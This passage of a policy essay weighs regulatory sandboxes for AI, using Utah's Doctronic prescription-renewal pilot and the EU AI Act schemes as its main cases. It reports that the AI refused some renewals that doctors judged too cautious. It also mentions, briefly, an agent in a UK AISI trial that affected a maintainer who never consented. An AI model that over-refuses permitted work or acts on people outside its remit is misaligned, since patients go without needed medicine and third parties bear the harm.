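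In the other 28% of cases, the AI declined to renew. Doctors agreed with 69% of these decisions and considered the rest too cautious. Across both groups, the first doctor therefore agreed with the AI in about 85% of cases. Excess caution is the safer mistake, but it can still harm a patient who runs out of medicine.

One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This may well improve the service. But if the company makes the AI less cautious after the first stage, the agreement rates from that stage will have been measured on an earlier version. Doctors should then review some of the new version's decisions before they take effect.

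The doctors who reviewed the cases worked with Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, said nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found potential weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later stages.

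Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in its first stage, so the AI had not yet renewed prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval. The results therefore provide no direct evidence of how patients fare when it does.

#### The dispute over the pilot

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. The board, which had not been consulted, argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at each renewal, and that people who keep renewing without an assessment can stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor approved every renewal in the first stage, and that Doctronic had to show consistent safety before moving to the next. The board and the AI office have since formed a joint working group.

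The American College of Physicians objected to the planned later stages, arguing that agreement between the AI and doctors does not by itself show that the AI is safe to use alone across the whole patient population. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that human review becomes occasional as such pilots advance.

Doctronic responds that current practice is also far from ideal. It says in its proposal that nearly all of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If that is right, the fair comparison is with ordinary renewals, including those that come late or never. Making that comparison would require data that an agreement rate doesn't provide, such as how many patients have a bad reaction or stop taking a drug they need.

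Utah now asks for somewhat better evidence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* says companies' public reports should give the current stage, the results that led to each move between stages, and how often people disagree with the AI and with each other. Comparing the two rates matters because a 9% disagreement rate with the AI would be alarming if doctors disagreed with each other 1% of the time, but unremarkable if they disagreed 10% of the time.

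The state has meanwhile expanded the programme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October that three new pilots, including Nolla's, could eventually provide treatment without human review. The other two cover routine prescription renewals and exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy. Utah approved all three before the first renewal pilot had reported any results from autonomous operation. This is defensible while each new pilot starts with full review, but the state is repeating a design before anyone has evaluated its most important stage.

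### Evidence on money, law and safety

The best evidence on regulatory sandboxes concerns fundraising. The Regulatory Review cites a major study of the FCA's scheme, which found that fintech firms raised significantly more capital after entering than comparable firms that didn't take part. Comparing similar firms makes it less likely that the difference arose simply because the scheme admitted better ones. But the regulator may still have chosen firms for qualities that investors also notice and that the researchers couldn't measure.

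The Future of Life Institute says firms that successfully completed the FCA's tests received 6.6 times as much fintech investment as their peers. This comparison doesn't count firms that fail or drop out, so the ratio could be large even if the scheme had no effect, because it would still separate strong firms from weak ones.

The institute also says that the scheme cut the average time for authorisation by 40%. Whether this gets firms to market sooner depends on whether the measured time includes the months spent in the sandbox. If authorisation normally takes ten months, a 40% cut brings it to six. But a firm that first spent six months in the sandbox would reach the market after twelve months, two months later than by the ordinary route. The firm might still prefer the sandbox, since it could learn early that its product was unlawful.

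Evidence on legal clarity is weaker but fairly consistent. Marcelin reports that studies of fintech sandboxes suggest they reduced legal uncertainty. A 2020 review by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that sandboxes may help authorities and new companies talk to each other, and a World Bank study of fintech also found benefits. Spain's guidelines show that a regulator can turn what it learns into advice for companies that never took part. These results are useful, but a company can understand the law better without its product becoming any safer.

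| Outcome | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More investment | A study of UK fintech firms against comparable outsiders | Investors may have favoured the same firms anyway |
| Faster authorisation | A reported 40% cut at the FCA | May leave out the time spent in the scheme |
| Clearer law | Fintech studies, reviews by the OECD and World Bank, and guidelines from Spain | Mostly descriptive, and little of it about AI |
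| Safety during the trial | Five months of Utah's prescription pilot | Small sample, company doctors, and full review beforehand |
| Safety after release | Almost none | Nobody seems to have compared participants' later safety record with that of similar products |

The last gap is the most serious for anyone using a regulatory sandbox to decide on promotion, because good results under supervision may not carry over to wider use. To find out, researchers would have to follow products after they leave the sandbox and record harm in the same way for products that never took part.

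The current schemes are also too small to show whether sandboxes reduce serious incidents. Suppose one in ten high-risk AI systems normally causes a serious incident in its first year, and a regulatory sandbox halves that rate. With 12 systems, the number in Spain's scheme, there would be a 54% chance of no serious incidents that year. If the sandbox had no effect, the chance would still be 28%. A first year without incidents would therefore be weak evidence that the scheme had worked.

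The EU's reporting rules may eventually help. Each authority has to publish an annual report, or a summary of one, covering incidents and lessons learned. The first is due a year after a sandbox opens, so a country that opens one at the August 2027 deadline won't have to report until the summer of 2028. Researchers could pool the results if the authorities all recorded incidents in the same way and kept following products after they left the sandbox, but the article requires neither.

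### Criticisms and replies

Each EU country runs its own scheme, and a common worry is that companies will choose the easiest regulator. Marcelin warns that AI companies may do this deliberately, and that some authorities will have more resources than others. The Commission is preparing common rules, national authorities coordinate through a European board, and countries can set up joint schemes. These measures should reduce differences in procedure, but they do less about differences in expertise, so an understaffed authority can follow every common rule and still miss a dangerous flaw.

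Resources may therefore be the bigger problem. The World Bank study warned that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits of a scheme. The AI Act requires countries to give their authorities enough resources, but that requirement alone can't produce experienced staff by August 2027. Small countries would benefit more from a shared scheme than from 27 weak national ones. An authority would also do better to supervise three trials closely than to admit 30 companies and read only their reports.

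Other critics think regulatory sandboxes make risky products look officially approved. The Regulatory Review describes the objection that they create a "façade of regulatory legitimacy" without dealing with wider risks. To prevent this, Utah's agreement states that it isn't an endorsement and bars Doctronic from advertising its participation without permission. Journalists and investors can still interpret it as an endorsement, since they tend to notice an approval more than its conditions.

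The criticism that these schemes are deregulation by another name fits some better than others. The EU's version protects companies from fines, but only if they cooperate, so it resembles supervised compliance. Utah suspends enforcement of rules that would otherwise prevent the product from operating, but the relief is temporary, narrow and easy to withdraw. That makes it a reasonable way to find out whether an old rule still makes sense. A ten-year waiver would be much closer to a permanent exemption, because many customers and companies would depend on it by the end.

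Whoever runs a scheme also has an interest in its success. Utah's AI office is supposed to foster innovation as well as protect the public, and the AI Act requires authorities to use their discretion to support innovation. A body that has promoted a pilot may find it hard to admit that it has failed. The EU partly addresses this by involving data-protection and other specialist authorities in the supervision. Utah's licensing division signed the Doctronic agreement, but the medical board learned about the pilot only after it had started. Consulting the board first would have taken the state little effort and might have produced the missing pass marks.

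Small firms may lack the lawyers and compliance staff to apply to a sandbox, even when entry is free. Some critics also say that liability for damage will deter developers from joining. This objection is weaker, because without liability the injured person would pay for the harm, despite having had much less say in whether the trial went ahead. Insurance or a compensation fund would be a better answer than removing liability.

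### Whether the schemes suit general-purpose agents

Regulatory sandboxes work best when a product has one purpose, one set of users and a regulator that understands it. An AI that renews prescriptions is such a product. Doctors already do this task, so there is a standard for comparison, and the state can list every drug the AI may handle. A general-purpose agent might also book flights and edit databases. No sandbox plan can specify safeguards for everything such an agent might do, and no single regulator knows all the fields involved.

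The simplest solution is to admit one function at a time. Utah's agreement allows Doctronic to use the regulatory relief only for the service in its proposal, and the same approach could cover one class of an agent's actions. But if each function needed 1,250 closely reviewed cases, as in Doctronic's first two stages, an agent with 50 functions would need 62,500. Regulators would have to reserve the process for the few actions that could do serious harm.

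Another difficulty is that an agent's model, tools and settings change frequently. A regulator might supervise a year of tests and then write an exit report about a version that nobody uses any more. It could require the company to keep the tested version for a set period or repeat some tests after each update, but either condition would make the scheme less attractive to companies.

Consent is also harder to obtain. Doctronic tells patients they are dealing with AI and lets them ask for a doctor at any point, but an agent with email or web access can affect people who never signed up, like the project maintainer in UK AISI's July trial. A plan for such an agent should therefore limit whom it may contact as well as what it may do for its user.

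The EU-level regulatory sandbox comes closest to fitting these agents. It would be open to systems that the AI Office supervises, including many that a company or corporate group builds on its own general-purpose model. An AI laboratory's own coding agent could qualify, but a start-up whose agent had the same strengths and faults would usually have to go to a national authority if it used another company's model. Small companies get priority access, but few make their own general-purpose models, so the priority may help hardly any agent developers.

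Many agents don't need legal relief. The invoice company can already let software pay its bills, as long as it accepts the losses and follows ordinary accounting and data-protection rules. A regulatory sandbox would give it some advice but wouldn't remove any legal obstacle, and no regulator would check its evidence. If the company wanted an outside check, it would probably do better to pay an auditor to examine the trial and the first few months of real payments.
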